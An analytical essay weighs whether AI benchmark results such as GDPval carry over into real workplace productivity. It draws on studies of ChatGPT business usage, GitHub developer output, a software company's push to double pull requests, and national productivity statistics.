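The experiment with short requests can't show the size of the effect. It used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's published score. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how professionals would have done with the same requests, and a person who has to guess the desired format will sometimes guess wrong too. Most employees would also ask for clarification, which the model couldn't do.

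The bigger limitation for measuring progress is that the experiment tested only one model. If shortening the prompts lowered GPT-4o's scores more than GPT-5's, the ordinary scores understate how much models improved at real work, and if it lowered them less, the ordinary scores overstate the improvement. Repeating the experiment with an older and a newer model would show which is true and would only require some more grading.

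Scores also fell as tasks got longer. Based on the published distribution of task times, the shorter half of the tasks in the gold subset accounts for at most a fifth of its total hours, so a score weighted by hours would probably be lower than the headline score.

A long task gives a model more chances to go wrong. About 83 per cent of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, if the losses that experts re-examined were typical. If a project needed five such deliverables, and each had an independent 83 per cent chance of being usable, all five would be usable about 39 per cent of the time.

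Models may do worse on long tasks because of the kinds of work involved, rather than the length itself. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects did not have lower success rates.

### Whether use at work followed the scores

If GDPval measures something that matters in jobs, people should turn to new models more in the kinds of work where scores rose most. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar looked for this pattern among users of ChatGPT's two business plans between 20 April and 22 November 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

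Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all its models grew 1.4-fold. The frontier models' share of requests therefore rose about 2.5-fold. Mokski and Sarkar compared 19 kinds of department and found that the frontier models' share of use tended to grow proportionally faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34.

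Squaring the correlation of 0.34 gives 0.12, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12 per cent of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are also compatible with no linear relationship. The true relationship could also be stronger than 0.34 if each department's GDPval gain is based on a handful of tasks, because noise in those gains would lower the measured correlation.

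Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause. Engineers may switch to any new model quickly, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 hardest on technical work. Departments that had hardly used frontier models could easily triple a tiny share. The number of requests is also an ambiguous sign of success, because someone who dislikes an answer may ask again. Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but "do not fully account for all of the factors" behind it.

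The study shows that OpenAI has GDPval results for GPT-5.6, although the company reported none when it launched the model. Newsroom America doesn't say whether professionals or an automated grader judged the work.

Another estimate suggests that the link between scores and use has weakened. According to EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026), a 10-point rise in model intelligence was associated with 20 per cent more developer traffic in October 2026, compared with nearly 69 per cent more in late 2025. One possible reason is that older models were already good enough for much of what developers wanted.

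### More code, but few more releases

Programming is the easiest job to study past the first deliverable, because software projects keep detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with colleagues who were also using AI privately.

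Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits, the small batches of changes that programmers save as they go. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with the idea of a weak link. Each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor of x while the human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit their data, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

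(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and assemble it. However large x becomes, the result never exceeds 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, which means that unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by less than 60 per cent.

The table applies the formula stage by stage to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The last column gives the measured effect of agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code.

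| Increase after adoption (%) | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | (starting value) | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 55 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 |
| Projects | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 |

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that someone else reviews. The formula has two adjustable values chosen to fit these measurements, which makes the close match less impressive. It implies that if AI helped only with writing code, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Interactive agents have already raised releases by more than that, presumably because they also help at later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages.

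The number of new apps has grown since the middle of 2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

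A GDPval deliverable is like one of the middle rows of this table. A model can write a sales proposal as well as an expert, but sales may still depend on how many customers the salesperson has time to visit.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit their AI use, so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

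Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the target was announced. Each developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept growing with further use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate the gain at a factor of 1.46. They treat its size as uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

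The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes made up more of the total. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers covered much of the shortfall. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but many defects don't show up in such counts. He and his colleagues also had no measure of what the added code was worth.

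Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in software projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This difference would be expected if tacit knowledge limits AI, because old code often contains decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer projects also use more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

The study's data can't separate growth due to better models from growth due to developers learning to use them. Anthropic released three models during the study, but when the researchers added an invented release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

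### Overstated ability or slow adoption

National productivity figures show no obvious surge. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global, who sees no sign that AI is raising productivity growth and no financial payoff outside the technology industry.

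The tests may overstate what models can do. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects. Designers often set difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of by human performance, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. GDPval largely avoids the first two problems by having professionals compare a model's work with an expert's, but training for the test could affect its later scores. GDPval also gives models clear requests and complete files, which is another reason to expect the same models to do less well in real jobs.

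The other reading is that businesses are slow to use abilities the models already have. Patwardhan and colleagues argue this by pointing to how slowly electricity and computers spread. Research that He and colleagues cite found that spending on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained people in new skills.

There is good evidence that adoption is incomplete. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative US survey to show that people use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Use also varies a great deal among workers doing very similar jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its agent Codex, while use elsewhere is lower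 and more uneven. The models' abilities can't explain these differences, because people have access to much the same models. But the differences don't prove that non-users are missing out, since some may have tried AI and found that it didn't help with their work.

Adoption also grew quickly in 2025. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that weekly messages in ChatGPT Enterprise had risen about eightfold in a year, while the average worker sent 30 per cent more. Most of the growth therefore came from more people using it, which could have happened without any improvement in the models.

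National productivity figures can't settle the dispute, because the effect would be small even if GDPval's scores carried over well. Suppose AI saves 23 per cent of the time on tasks like GDPval's, as Zeinali and colleagues measured. Suppose half the workers in the 44 occupations use it, and such tasks fill half their hours. AI would then free about 6 per cent of the total time worked in these occupations. Pay in these occupations is roughly a tenth of GDP, so the gain would be worth about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which would be very hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

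The software studies suggest that both readings are incomplete. Even if a model is as good at one step as the tests indicate and companies adopt it eagerly, finished output will rise only a little if people still do the next step at their old speed. Wider adoption of the same tools would not remove that limit. Companies would also have to change the later steps, or models would have to become good enough to do them.

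### What would separate the two readings

The best evidence on why the gains are missing would come from a company that has already given everyone AI and reorganised its work around it. If slow adoption is the reason, such a company should already be producing much more finished work per employee, such as completed audits or features that customers use. If the tests overstate ability, its gains should be small. The company that He and colleagues studied comes close to this description, but they could count only pull requests.

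Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI's median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Legal staff can generate 13 times as much text without resolving 13 times as many legal questions, so the figure measures their adoption of AI, not how much more work they get done.

A more direct test would use requests as employees receive them, including the unclear ones. The model could use the company's software and ask colleagues questions, and the researchers would record how often the company used the result. If models did nearly as well as on GDPval, lack of ability could not be the main obstacle. Much worse results would mean that GDPval's tidy tasks overstate how well models can do real work.

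Hong and colleagues have begun testing models on tasks from their own organisation, which require gathering context and using tools. When their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own work in February 2026, AI failed every task. The best models scored 65 per cent in October, but on a different and larger set of tasks, so the two trials don't measure how much models improved in between. Measuring that would require giving the same tasks to older models as well, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.
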